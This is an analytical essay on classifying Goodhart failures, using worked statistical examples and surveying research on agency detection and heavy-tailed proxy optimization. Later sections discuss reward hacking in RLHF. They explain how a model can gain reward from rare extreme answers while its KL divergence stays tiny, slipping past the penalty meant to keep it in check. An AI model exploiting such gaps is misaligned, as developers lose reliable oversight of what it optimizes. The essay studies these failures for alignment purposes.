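| Set up the filter | 0 | 0 |

An owner who chooses the plan that leaves the fewest messages will choose the filter. This is selection, because comparing the plans doesn't change them. It selects for the difference between an empty inbox and finished work, which fits Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a regressional failure.

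This redescription always works, because anyone who intervenes has chosen an action from some list, even if the list had only two items. Every causal failure could therefore be called a selection among actions, which would leave the causal category empty. An analyst can avoid this by sampling from the population in which somebody observed the link between proxy and goal. The owner learned that an empty inbox goes with finished work by observing ordinary days, not by surveying plans. The failure disappears when the analyst samples from ordinary days, so the causal label fits better.

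This rule settles the inbox example but not every case. Suppose a company had surveyed hundreds of employees' email habits, including their use of filters. It would have observed the link across plans. If it then copied the habits of whoever had the emptiest inbox, it would be selecting from the right population, and "regressional" would be a fair description of the result.

### The same act by a different person

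Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes test scores, and they say in a footnote that they assume the teacher is the regulator. The case is different if the teacher is an agent regulated by someone else.

If a private tutor keeps weekly marks to track a pupil's progress and rounds them all up, the tutor has spoiled their own measure, which is a causal failure. If a teacher whose pay depends on the class average rounds up the same marks, the failure is adversarial, because the measure spoiled is the head teacher's. In both cases the changes to the marks are the same, the records are useless, and the pupils are unaffected.

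The label can also change while the teacher's position stays the same. A parent who chooses schools by their published results may see the school as a single body that altered its own figures, while the head teacher sees it as forty people, one of whom cheated. The failure is causal if the school is the optimizer and the teacher is part of it, because the optimizer has then manipulated its own metric. The failure is adversarial if the teacher is a separate agent.

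The classification may also depend on what the tutor knew. Manheim's joint paper with Garrabrant allows causal failures without any mistake, but Manheim's *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* describes them as always "a mistake of understanding". On that view, if the tutor knowingly rounds up the marks, the natural explanation is that the tutor wanted something else, such as a pleasant conversation with the parents. The tutor then looks like an agent with a separate goal, so defining causal failure as a mistake moves deliberate manipulation into the adversarial category, even when only one person is involved.

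### How adversarial failures reuse the other mechanisms

The adversarial category differs from the regressional, extremal and causal categories because it is defined by who causes a failure rather than by what goes wrong between a proxy and a goal. Manheim and Garrabrant accept this, and say that other agents can create failures of any of the other three kinds. Their adversarial subtypes differ in whether the optimizer rewarded the agent and in what the agent then did.

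| Subtype | Did the optimizer offer a reward? | What the other agent does | Mechanism reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial misalignment | No | Selects or intervenes, knowing which proxy the optimizer will use | Regressional, extremal or causal |
| Normal cobra effect | Yes | Intervenes | Causal |
| Non-causal cobra effect | Yes | Selects | Regressional or extremal |

The normal cobra effect takes its name from the supposed British bounty on cobras in colonial India. At first the number of dead cobras handed in depended on how many wild ones people killed. Then people began to breed them:

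wild cobras killed → dead cobras handed in ← cobras bred

Breeding is an ignored additional cause, in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms. Nobody bred cobras before the reward, so breeding was constant at zero, and even perfect records from those years could not have shown that it could affect the count. The breeders raised the count through a causal arrow that bypassed the goal. If the authorities had bred the cobras themselves to improve their figures, the graph would be the same but the failure would be causal.

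In a non-causal cobra effect, the agents only choose among things that already exist. Suppose the authorities had wanted to reduce snakebites in the towns. Hunters might have killed only cobras in remote fields, where they were easiest to catch. These cobras would all have been wild, but killing many of them would not have made the towns safer. The number of cobras killed would have become a noisier measure of safety, as in a regressional failure.

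For adversarial misalignment, Manheim and Garrabrant give a small model, which can describe a publisher that knows how the school chooses reading programmes. Each programme has a score gain, the sum of a real reading gain and X, where X is anything that raises scores without improving reading. The publisher's profit on a programme is a separate variable. Take all three as independent and normal, with mean zero (the average programme) and variance 1. The publisher submits a programme to the school only if

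profit × X > 1.

About one draft in ten passes. Some of these have a high profit and a flattering X. The others have a low profit and an unflattering X. They are odd programmes to submit, but the school will reject most of them because their scores are low. Every submitted programme with flattering scores is also more profitable than average, so when the school picks the top scorers, it picks profitable programmes without knowing that profit exists.

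The school loses from this too. A programme with X near zero rarely passes the publisher's filter, so the variance of X among submitted programmes rises from 1 to about 2.3. In the best straight-line prediction, each point of score gain now corresponds to about 0.3 points of reading gain, down from 0.5.

Manheim and Garrabrant add that the publisher's measure, profit × X, need not track profit until the school acts. The covariance of profit with profit × X is the average of X times the variance of profit. Across all drafts the average of X is zero, so the covariance is zero. Among programmes that the school would choose for their scores, X is positive on average, and so is the covariance. (The paper claims zero correlation for a normal X with any mean, but this is true only when the mean is zero.)

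In this example, the publisher selected and then the school selected, but nobody intervened on anything. An analyst who leaves profit out of the graph will see a noisy test and call the failure regressional. For the programmes already submitted, that analyst will predict reading gains just as well as someone who knows about the publisher.

The two analysts disagree about what will happen next. If the distortion were only noise, the school could remove it by switching to a test whose errors are unrelated to those of the old one. But a publisher that learns of the switch will start to filter its drafts by the new test. Similarly, a team can stop the basketball players in *Goodhart Taxonomy* from lying about their height by measuring them itself, but this gives players a reason to find ways to measure taller. Calling a failure adversarial adds a prediction that the mechanism will change in response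 to the remedy, which is a good reason to keep the category even though all its mechanisms come from the other categories.

### Power over people who agree

One forum writer tried to apply the taxonomy to agreement as a proxy for something more valuable, such as being right. People with power get more agreement, and the writer couldn't decide what sort of failure that was. The writer first called it adversarial, then causal, then regressional, then adversarial again, and invited readers to argue for extremal.

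The writer hesitated because some people deceive a powerful person on purpose, which is plainly adversarial, while others give way more often in arguments without hostility and perhaps without noticing. In the second case, power looked to the writer like a noise variable that happened to raise agreement.

When a manager's staff agree with every proposal, the label for the failure depends on the causal story. If the manager trusts the people who agree most, the manager has selected on agreement, a proxy that depends partly on the manager's rank, and the failure is regressional. If the manager sought promotion to win more arguments, that is an intervention, and the failure is causal. If the staff agree because they want good appraisals, the failure is adversarial. All of these may be true at once, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that the forms often occur together.

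So the writer's changes of mind concerned facts as well as words, since whether the manager sought the promotion and whether the staff want good appraisals are both matters of fact. It remains unclear how to classify the employee who nods out of habit. The habit may well have begun as a way to please people with power, but it could continue after it has stopped bringing any benefit. To classify it, an analyst needs some account of when behaviour belongs to an agent with a goal.

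### Finding agents in a causal model

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed formal account for this purpose. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the ground is icy, and it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gets it 30% of the time. If an experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it won't change shape when somebody widens the pipe.

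To show this in a graph, Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mouse's mechanism variable is its rule for choosing a direction. The experimenter changes the other mechanisms one at a time and records which changes alter the rule, then repeats this with some of the causal links cut. If the rule stops responding once the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, the choice is a decision. If the rule still responds to a variable's mechanism after all of that variable's own effects are removed, the mouse values the variable for its own sake. The mouse values the cheese for its own sake, but it values its position only as a means of reaching the cheese.

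Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct decisions and goals under five assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that they can learn about the experimenter's changes. Both are strong assumptions for schools and cobra breeders, but the basic experiment is useful even without the theorem. If the authorities had paid only for cobras that people could prove were wild, and breeding had stopped, that would be good evidence that the breeders bred cobras for the money. Likewise, the manager could tell the staff that an outside panel will write their appraisals. Employees who nod to please the manager will probably nod less, while those who nod out of habit will carry on.

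Whether a thermostat counts as an agent under this definition depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. The thermostat alone is not an agent, because if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, it would still switch the heater on when the room was cold. But the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because the policy no longer adapts.

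This matters for Ashton's simulated dog, which learned to press a button that changes the barometer but not the weather. After training ends, the dog will keep pressing even if the button is disconnected, so the finished program is not an agent by this definition and can't make the failure adversarial. Training does adapt. A designer who regards training as a tool will count it as part of the optimizer and classify the failure as causal, but one who regards it as a second agent pursuing reward could call the failure adversarial.

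Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on which variables the analyst includes. If a decision is missing from the graph, the procedure labels its effects as decisions, and if a goal is missing, it labels the causes of that goal as goals. If an analyst of the cobra story had no variable for breeding, the number of dead cobras handed in would be labelled as somebody's decision. If the analyst left out the payments instead, the breeders would appear to want dead cobras for their own sake. In both cases the analyst would correctly detect an agent but be wrong about what it does or why.

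The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the graph is. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning system with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts their rewards. A detailed graph of this system has two agents with different goals, while a coarser graph has one, and they count both graphs as accurate. Their procedure also merges two agents who share a goal, such as a person and a robot helping them. They regard this as an error to fix, but it does little harm to a Goodhart diagnosis, because an adversarial failure needs an agent whose goal differs from the optimizer's.

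*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) raises the more awkward problem that Kenton and colleagues never specify in *Discovering Agents* what makes a variable a mechanism. An analyst can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only in the version that includes them. MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both papers.

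MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure that avoids this. It is how much better an observer could predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, the measure ranges from 0 if the mouse moves at random to 0.69 if it always goes towards the cheese. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time gets 0.19. The measure treats agency as a matter of degree, which suits cases like the manager's staff, who nod partly out of habit.

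Their measure still depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any system with fixed behaviour counts as fully goal-directed towards its own actions, and a system that pursues something nobody measured may get a misleadingly low value. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence based on the chosen variables, so a low value doesn't show that the system has no goal. An analyst who measures the publisher's behaviour against pupils' reading alone could easily miss its pursuit of profit.

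Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that whether a system is an agent can only be judged relative to a frame of reference. They say an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to that goal, and they argue that each requirement depends on a prior choice by the observer. For the boundary, they use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, who may or may not treat the stick as part of their own body. The parent and the head teacher disagree in the same way over whether the teacher is part of the school. For goals, they note that even a broken thermostat fixed at 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of setting 20 degrees.

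Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that their view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes that genuine agency occurs only in systems capable of the highest of three classes of information processing. Because this condition is only necessary, it may rule out rocks but cannot establish that any particular system is an agent.

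A Goodhart diagnosis also doesn't need the frame independence that the objection requires. Speed is relative to a frame of reference too, and people measure it easily once they agree on one. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest that observers might choose frames by how well the frames predict or explain. By that standard, a school about to change its test is better off with a graph that includes the publisher's profit, because only that graph predicts that the publisher will change its submissions.

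None of these accounts settles whether an agent is the optimizer or its adversary. If a teacher stops altering test scores when the head teacher stops basing pay on them, that shows the teacher altered them for the money. A head who altered scores to protect the school's funding would also stop if the funding no longer depended on them. Both are agents by Kenton and colleagues' definition. An analyst has to decide whose goal the scores were supposed to serve before calling one failure adversarial and the other causal.

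## Noise, ordinary range and the line between regressional and extremal failure

People usually distinguish regressional from extremal failures by what happens to the goal as the optimizer pushes harder. In a regressional failure, the goal keeps improving, though by less than the proxy suggests. In an extremal failure, it improves for a while and then gets worse. At the school with normal noise, average skill is half the score, so a higher score always predicts higher average skill. An extremal failure would mean that the pupils who scored 8 read worse than those who scored 4.

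Garrabrant's mathematical example of an extremal failure starts with a proxy and a goal that are jointly normal and correlated, then removes every case outside a large circle around the average. The circle represents a limit on what is possible. An optimizer samples cases and picks the one with the highest proxy value. At first, larger samples improve both the proxy and the goal. With an enormous sample, the pick lies at the point on the circle's edge where the proxy is highest and the goal is back at its average of 0.

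For example, suppose both variables have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8 and the circle has radius 5. By Pythagoras's theorem, a case with a proxy value of 4 can have a goal value of at most 3, while the correlation alone would predict 3.2. At a proxy value of 4.9 the limit is about 1 and the prediction is 3.9, and at 5 the limit is 0 and the prediction is 4. The prediction falls outside the circle when the proxy value exceeds about 3.9, which happens in only one case in 20,000, so the limit does not show up in a sample of ordinary size.

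### Rare large errors

Independent noise can produce the same rise and fall without any boundary. Suppose that skill causes the score and has variance 1, as before, but the school's scanner misreads one answer sheet in a hundred at random. The noise is independent of skill and has a standard deviation of 10 on the misread sheets and 1 on the rest.

Among pupils whose sheets the scanner read properly, average skill at a given score is half that score. Among the rest, the score has variance 101, and average skill is the score divided by 101. The school doesn't know which sheets the scanner misread, so its best estimate of a pupil's skill is the average of the two, weighted by the chance of each case.

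| Score | Chance that the scanner misread the sheet | Average skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 7% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 39% | 1.5 |
| 6 | 91% | 0.3 |
| 8 | 99.99% | 0.1 |

At a score of 6, for instance, the estimate is 9% of 3 plus 91% of 0.06. Average skill peaks at 1.9, at a score of about 4.3, then falls to about 0.08 before climbing again. It would not return to 1.9 until a score of about 190.

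Selecting everyone above a threshold makes the reversal start at a lower score. Pupils who score above 3 have an average skill of about 1.4, those above 4 about 0.95, and those above 6 only 0.13. Even with a threshold of 4, 60% of the pupils who pass have sheets that the scanner misread.

Eric Neyman works through a similar case in the essay *How much do you believe your results*. A health department runs 2,000 trials, half with a noise level of 1 and half with a noise level of 3, and an outsider sees the results without knowing which trials were noisier. As the measured result rises, the expected quality of the treatment goes up, then down, then up again. If the noise levels instead follow a log-normal distribution, so that a few trials are extremely noisy, expected quality goes up and then down without rising again. It peaks at a measured result of about 2.8, which suggests a treatment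 at only the 72nd percentile.

Two analysts who agree about everything the scanner did can still classify the school's failure differently. The noise analyst models every pupil's score as skill + noise, where the noise is occasionally large. In this model the failure is regressional, because the school selected on the score and therefore also on noise. The regime analyst says that skill is about half the score up to a score of about 5 and nearly unrelated to it above that. In this model the failure is extremal, because the school selected pupils whose scores were above the point where the relation changes.

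Both descriptions fit because they specify the same joint distribution of skill and scores. One gives the spread of skill and a rule for the score at each level of skill, and the other gives the spread of scores and a rule for skill at each score. The rule for the score is the same at every level of skill, but the rule for skill changes sharply a little above a score of 5, where misread sheets begin to outnumber the others. Manheim and Garrabrant write their regressional equation as a rule for the proxy, M = G + noise, and their regime-change equation as a rule for the goal, so the same records can match both. The noise analyst's description is closer to how the scores came about, but the school needs the regime analyst's because it has the scores and wants to know about skill.

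The published criteria don't settle the label either. The failure is extremal by the usual contrast, because progress reverses, and also by Garrabrant's test, because it would disappear if proxy and goal were jointly normal. If the noise were normal with the same overall variance, average skill would be a third of the score everywhere, with no reversal.

But in Manheim and Garrabrant's treatment of overlooked causes, the label depends on what the school assumed. An overlooked cause of the score makes the regressional failure worse if it has the same distribution as the error the school expected. Otherwise, the failure is model insufficiency, which is extremal. With the same pupils, scores and prize, a school that had allowed for its scanner's rare errors would therefore have a regressional failure, and a school that had assumed normal noise would have an extremal one.

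*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* classifies an extremal failure as an error about function, and mistaking a fat-tailed distribution for a thin-tailed one as an error about randomness. The distinction is hard to apply here, because a school that assumed normally distributed noise was wrong about randomness and, as a direct result, about how skill depends on the score.

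The label matters in practice if the school uses it to choose a remedy. Garrabrant advises choosing the highest proxy value when the failure is only regressional, and a high value that is not too far from the familiar ones when it is extremal. The school should follow the extremal advice, since a pupil who scored 4 is a much better choice than one who scored 8. It could also retest its top scorers, which is a standard remedy for noise. If the scanner caused a score of 8, the pupil will probably score near the average the second time. If the pupil scores 8 again, the cause is more lasting than a misread sheet.

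### What the results on tails assume

Several mathematical papers address when selection on a noisy proxy stops helping. This depends mostly on the tails of the distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. In a power law, for example, the chance falls as a power of x.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a forum post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, explains why tails matter. In a normal distribution, extreme values become rare so quickly that fewer than 1% of cases at least 4 standard deviations above average are also at least 5 above. A very high total of goal and noise therefore most likely comes from a fair amount of each. With heavy tails, extreme values become rare more slowly, and a very high total most likely comes almost entirely from one source. If the noise has the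 heavier tail, that source is almost always the noise.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) assume in all but one worst-case theorem that the discrepancy between proxy and goal is independent of the goal. They then track the correlation between proxy and goal among the cases with the highest proxy values.

| Goal | Discrepancy | As selection gets harder |
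|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The correlation reaches zero and the goal levels off |
| Normal | Normal | The correlation falls towards zero very slowly and the goal keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The correlation turns negative, and the goal rises and then falls back to its average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The correlation approaches 1 |
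| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The correlation turns negative |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful. The negative correlation arises because pupils with low skill need larger errors to reach the threshold than pupils with high skill. Under a power law, errors that have to be large to pass a threshold tend to pass it by a wide margin, so the less skilled pupils tend to end up further above it. For a bounded goal with power-law noise, they suggest that keeping less than the top 14% may do harm even when the overall correlation is 0.99.

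*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more general results about selection above a threshold, again with independent noise. If the noise is heavy-tailed and the goal has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average goal value of the selected cases returns to the average for all cases as the threshold rises. If the tail of the noise is lighter than any exponential and the goal has no upper bound, the average goal value of the selected cases grows without limit.

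The school's misread sheets show that such a limit may reveal little about realistic scores. A mixture of two normal distributions is light-tailed, so the favourable theorem applies and average skill eventually grows without bound. But it first drops from 1.9 to almost zero, and it recovers only at scores that no pupil will ever get.

In practice, large errors are often more common than a normal distribution predicts. Bailey (2016) analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and other fields. Disagreements of five standard deviations were up to 100,000 times as frequent as normal errors would imply, and the differences between measurements of the same quantity followed heavy-tailed distributions. An analyst who assumes normal noise by default is therefore making a strong assumption about the top of the range.

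Kwa and Thomas classify the loss of all progress under heavy-tailed noise as regressional, and titled a technical follow-up *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. In the discussion under their first post, they explain that they assumed independence because they wanted to study regressional failure, although they considered extremal failure more important overall. By Garrabrant's test, however, the same failure would be extremal, because it disappears when everything is normal.

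If the noise is independent of skill, a pupil with more skill is never less likely to pass a threshold than a pupil with less. The pupils above any threshold must therefore be at least as skilled on average as the whole school. If a large selected group is worse than average, independent noise cannot be the whole explanation. This is a useful check on the noise analyst, but it doesn't define extremal failure, because in Garrabrant's circle example the goal also falls back only to its average.

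The outcome can be much worse if the noise depends on the goal. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the noise has a mean of zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is thicker where the goal's value is lower. The average value of the goal then falls without limit as the optimizer selects harder.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the independence assumption. In their normal case, the outcome stays benign. In their other case, the goal is exponentially distributed with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, while the discrepancy is heavy-tailed and tends to be large where the goal is small. As the threshold rises, the average goal falls towards 0, and surprisingly, it falls faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail. Doubling a high threshold divides the average goal by about four if the density of the discrepancy falls as the cube of its size, and by about eight if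 it falls as the fourth power.

These papers also define a strong effect differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call an effect strong if the correlation turns negative among the top cases, while Majka and El-Mhamdi call it strong only if the goal falls to its minimum. The effect for a bounded goal with independent power-law noise is therefore strong under the earlier paper's definition and weak under the later one's.

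Thomas and Kwa discuss an example that makes dependence look even more delicate. Skill is normal with variance 1, and the noise has variance 4 for pupils within 1 point of average skill, but pupils further from the average get no noise. This is a better test than one with noise of variance 4 for everyone, since it measures the best readers perfectly. Yet as the threshold rises, the average skill of the pupils above it approaches 1 instead of growing without limit, because the excellent readers no longer get the lucky errors that would have carried them over. (The discussion puts the limit at 0, but it is 1 because, among the pupils with noise, those with a skill near 1 need the smallest errors to pass.)

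Some readers of the post doubted that independent noise sensibly models the failures people worry about. One pointed out that smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but would indicate nothing in a world where models of people far outnumbered real people. That reader saw a proxy as reliable in an "ordinary" domain and unreliable elsewhere, which is the regime analyst's view. Kwa and colleagues themselves say that independence doesn't seem to hold in practice.

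### Why the tails come apart

The best-known dispute about this boundary concerns *Why the tails come apart*, a 2014 forum post by Gregory Lewis. Lewis noticed that the most extreme cases on one variable are rarely the most extreme on another, even when the two are well correlated. For example, the players with the fastest recorded tennis serves were not the best players of their time.

Lewis considered two explanations. One is a hidden trade-off. A fast serve helps up to a point, but players who concentrate on it too much neglect the rest of their game. Lewis guessed that such trade-offs are common but thought it would be odd if one lay behind every case. The other explanation, which doesn't require a trade-off, is that a scatter plot of two correlated variables usually forms an ellipse, and the point furthest to the right on an ellipse is not the highest point.

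Lewis gives a simple model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. Suppose ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence and about 500 are 3 above. The ten are richer on average. But some of the 500 are probably also 2 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and they will be richer than a typical member of the ten. The richest person is therefore probably not the most intelligent, even though more intelligence always helps in this model.

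A reader of Garrabrant's taxonomy would have classified the tails coming apart as extremal failure, because a picture in Lewis's post looked almost exactly like what the reader had imagined for Garrabrant's circle example. The reader also asked whether extremal failure was just a special case of regressional failure. Garrabrant replied that it was not, but that the two cannot be completely separated because regressional failure is always present. The tails still come apart in a plain joint normal distribution, and that is regressional failure. With the circle added, strong optimization is "actively working against you" rather than only missing the best case.

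Garrabrant's classification matches Lewis's preferred explanation, and the trade-off that Lewis set aside would have been extremal. The reader's picture could not have distinguished between the two explanations, since both predict that the top case on one variable is not the top case on the other. To tell them apart, someone would have to check whether the average goal value starts to fall as the proxy value increases.

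A falling correlation doesn't distinguish regressional from extremal failure either. A commenter on Lewis's post points out that the correlation weakens in any narrow slice of the data, even one from the middle, because the slice removes most of the real variation and leaves the noise. In the school's records with normal noise, the correlation is about 0.27 among pupils who scored within 0.7 of the average, as low as among those who scored above 4.

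The misread sheets are a stronger objection to Garrabrant's reply. They make strong optimization harm the school even when there is no circle or other limit on what is possible. A reversal therefore shows that something differs from the plain normal case, but the difference could be in the shape of the noise.

The forum writer who applied the taxonomy to agreement described regressional and extremal failures as the same type of error, differing greatly in degree. In the writer's examples, having some power over the people who agree with you is a regressional problem, and being the dictator of a small country is an extremal one. The writer kept both terms because most people benefit from advice not to give too much weight to agreement from subordinates, while few need advice about becoming a dictator. On this view, regressional failures happen within the normal range of experience and extremal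 ones outside it.

For the misread sheets, regressional and extremal failure seem to differ in degree. The chance of a misread sheet climbs with the score, from 0.4% to 7%, 39% and 91%, and no particular score separates one kind of failure from the other. The circle is different, because the cause of the reversal is absent from most of the range and then becomes dominant. But even where the difference is one of degree, we still have to explain where the normal range ends.

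### Where the ordinary range ends

In practice the edge of the ordinary range is vague, because observations thin out gradually and a handful of them may not show much.

Suppose the school has records for 200 pupils, the noise is normal and the score has variance 2. On average, about 0.5 pupils would score above 4, and there is a 63% chance that none do. If none do, a straight line and a line that bends at 4 fit the records equally well, because they differ only above 4. If the scanner misreads one sheet in a hundred, there is still about an even chance that none of the 200 pupils scores above 5. At that error rate, the school would need records for about 6,000 pupils to expect 20 scores above 5.

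Ordinary statistical error bars give little warning. A comment on *Why the tails come apart* quotes the standard formula for the variance of a prediction from a straight line fitted to N cases:

σ² × (1 + 1/N + (x − average)² / sum of squared deviations),

where σ² is the variance of the goal around the line and x is the proxy value of the new case. With 200 pupils and normal noise, the standard error of a predicted skill is 0.71 at an average score and only 0.76 at a score of 8. The school would predict a skill of 4, give or take 0.76, whereas with rare misread sheets the true average is 0.1. The formula assumes that the straight line continues, so it cannot show where the line stops being reliable.

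Another disagreement is over whether leaving the observed range is enough for a Goodhart failure. A commenter objected to Garrabrant's sugar example, arguing that extra sugar would have benefited our ancestors too, and that a preference that overshoots when sugar is plentiful is ordinary extrapolation beyond the data. Garrabrant answered that a mismatch with past data counts as a Goodhart failure when the proxy is large because somebody optimized it. An analyst therefore has to know how the proxy got so high, as well as how high it is, before calling a failure extremal.

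In AI training, developers often define the ordinary range by a distance between distributions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model on people's judgments to score a language model's answers, then train the language model to get higher scores. They penalize the language model for moving far from the original "base" model, hoping to keep it where the reward model is accurate. They usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models behave identically. Experiments on reward models by Gao and others support the idea, since true performance began to fall once the distance grew too large.

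Kwa and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence can be misleading when rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose a base model produces an answer with a reward of 10,000 once in a million tries, and a new model does so once in a thousand but otherwise behaves the same. The average reward rises by about 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006. By that measure the new model has hardly left the ordinary range, although nearly all of its gain comes from answers far outside it. When they sampled rewards from two open reward models, most of the results looked light-tailed, so the danger may not have applied to those models.

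A stricter measure of distance from the base model helps. In a comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a co-author cites a 2025 result by Cassidy Laidlaw that uses chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of how much more common each answer becomes. It would be about 1 in the example above. Laidlaw proved that a limit on this distance, together with a minimum correlation between proxy and goal, also limits the gap between proxy and goal. But the new model then cannot do much that the base model almost never does, so the guarantee is useful mainly when the base model is already capable.

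The way an optimizer selects also affects how far it can leave the ordinary range. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies a simpler method, in which a model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. For a class of distributions that includes some heavy tails but excludes power laws, it finds that this method avoids the severe failure possible under a KL penalty. Keeping the best of n makes any answer at most n times as likely as before, so a rare answer stays fairly rare unless n is very large.

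Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the work on tails. They argue that because nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can know the tail of the discrepancy, or tell in advance which regime a general-purpose AI system is in or where its breaking point lies. They conclude that harmful over-optimization is a plausible default and that developers need a limit on optimization. Their claim about the breaking point is well supported for anyone who has data only from the ordinary range, as the school's 200 records illustrate. Their claim about the default is weaker, because the theorems cover particular families of distributions, and not knowing the tail doesn't make a harmful one likely. A school can also learn about its own tail by listening to its highest scorers read, without fully defining reading skill.

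## Omitted variables and the line between extremal and causal failure

*Goodhart Taxonomy* uses Robert Wadlow as its example of an extremal failure. He grew to 8 feet 11 inches because his pituitary gland produced far too much growth hormone. He needed leg braces to walk, had little feeling in his legs and feet, and died in 1940, aged 22, of an infection that began when a faulty brace irritated his ankle. A scout who had seen ability rise with height among ordinary basketball players, and assumed the trend continued to Wadlow's height, would have expected him to be a superb player.

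The post mentions the disorder, but its definition of an extremal failure refers only to the proxy and the goal. An analyst therefore has to decide whether to give the disorder its own variable, and the label depends on that decision.

### Three accounts of the same height

The simplest graph has one arrow, from height to ability. Extra height improves ability up to a point, then reduces it by straining the joints and slowing the player down. In this "curve graph", a scout who picks the tallest candidates selects players past that point, so the failure is extremal.

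A "disorder graph" adds a variable and two arrows:

- disorder → height
- disorder → ability
- height → ability

To see what the extra variable does, take some invented numbers. One person in 1,000 has the disorder, which is far more than in reality. Height is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 among people without the disorder, and normal with mean 6 and variance 1 among people with it. The rule for ability is

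ability = height/2 − 4 × disorder + noise,

where disorder is 1 for people who have it and 0 for everyone else. Each unit of height adds half a point of ability for everybody, and the disorder takes away 4 points.

A height of 3 is equally far from both averages, so the share of people with the disorder at that height is the same as in the whole population, 0.1%. A height of 4 is about 400 times as common among people with the disorder as among people without it. This turns odds of 1 to 999 into about 0.4 to 1, so 29% of people at that height have the disorder. A height of 5 is about 160,000 times as common among people with the disorder.

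| Height | Share with the disorder | Average ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0002% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 29% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 99.4% | −1.5 |
| 6 | 99.998% | −1.0 |

At a height of 4, people without the disorder have an average ability of 2 and people with it have an average of −2, so the mixture averages 0.8. Average ability peaks at about 1.7, at a height of 3.5, and reaches its lowest point near 4.8. Every rule in the graph is linear and stays the same throughout, so the relation between height and ability reverses only because the share of people with the disorder changes.

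The scout in this graph has selected on height while ignoring one of its causes. The scanner's misreading of a few answer sheets was also a rare hidden event that produced a reversal, but it didn't change any pupil's skill, whereas the disorder lowers ability. Selecting hard on height therefore does worse than picking people at random. People with a height above 4 have an average ability of about −0.9, compared with 0 for the population. The scout would get little warning from ordinary data, because the disorder lowers the overall correlation between height and ability only from 0.50 to 0.49 (if ability has a variance of 1 among people without the disorder).

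In a third account, a coach raises the height of ordinary children by inducing the disorder. Their height goes up by 6 on average, which adds 3 points of ability, but the disorder also takes away 4, so their ability falls by 1 point overall. The records of ordinary players suggested a gain of 3 points. The failure is causal because the coach has intervened on a shared cause of height and ability.

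The curve graph makes the same prediction about the coach, since average ability at a height of 6 is −1. Inducing the disorder therefore can't show which graph is right. Their predictions differ for an imaginary treatment that adds height and does nothing else. If it took healthy people to a height of 5, their average ability would be −1.5 according to the curve graph and 2.5 according to the disorder graph.

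The best plan for a scout also depends on which graph is correct. Under the curve graph, it is to stop at a height of about 3.5 and accept an average ability of 1.7. Under the disorder graph, a scout with a medical test can keep choosing tall people, because healthy candidates above 4 have an average ability of 2.1. If the curve graph is correct, the test adds nothing to what the scout can tell from height.

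The evidence on gigantism gives some support to both graphs. A medical review, *Growth hormone in disease and treatment*, lists muscle weakness, heart problems and joint problems among the disorder's symptoms. Muscle weakness is hard to explain by height alone, so the disorder probably has a direct arrow to ability. But the joint problems could come partly from the person's height and weight, which would put them on the path through height. The disorder also doesn't reduce ability by a fixed amount. George Bell, who was 7 feet 8 inches tall and said he had gigantism, played basketball in college and then professionally.

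### Different ways to set the same variable

The coach's plan corresponds to do(disorder = 1) in the graph. It differs from do(height = 6), which, as defined earlier, cuts the arrow from the disorder to height and leaves the disorder unchanged. Someone whose graph contains only height and ability can't express this difference and would naturally describe both actions as setting height to 6.

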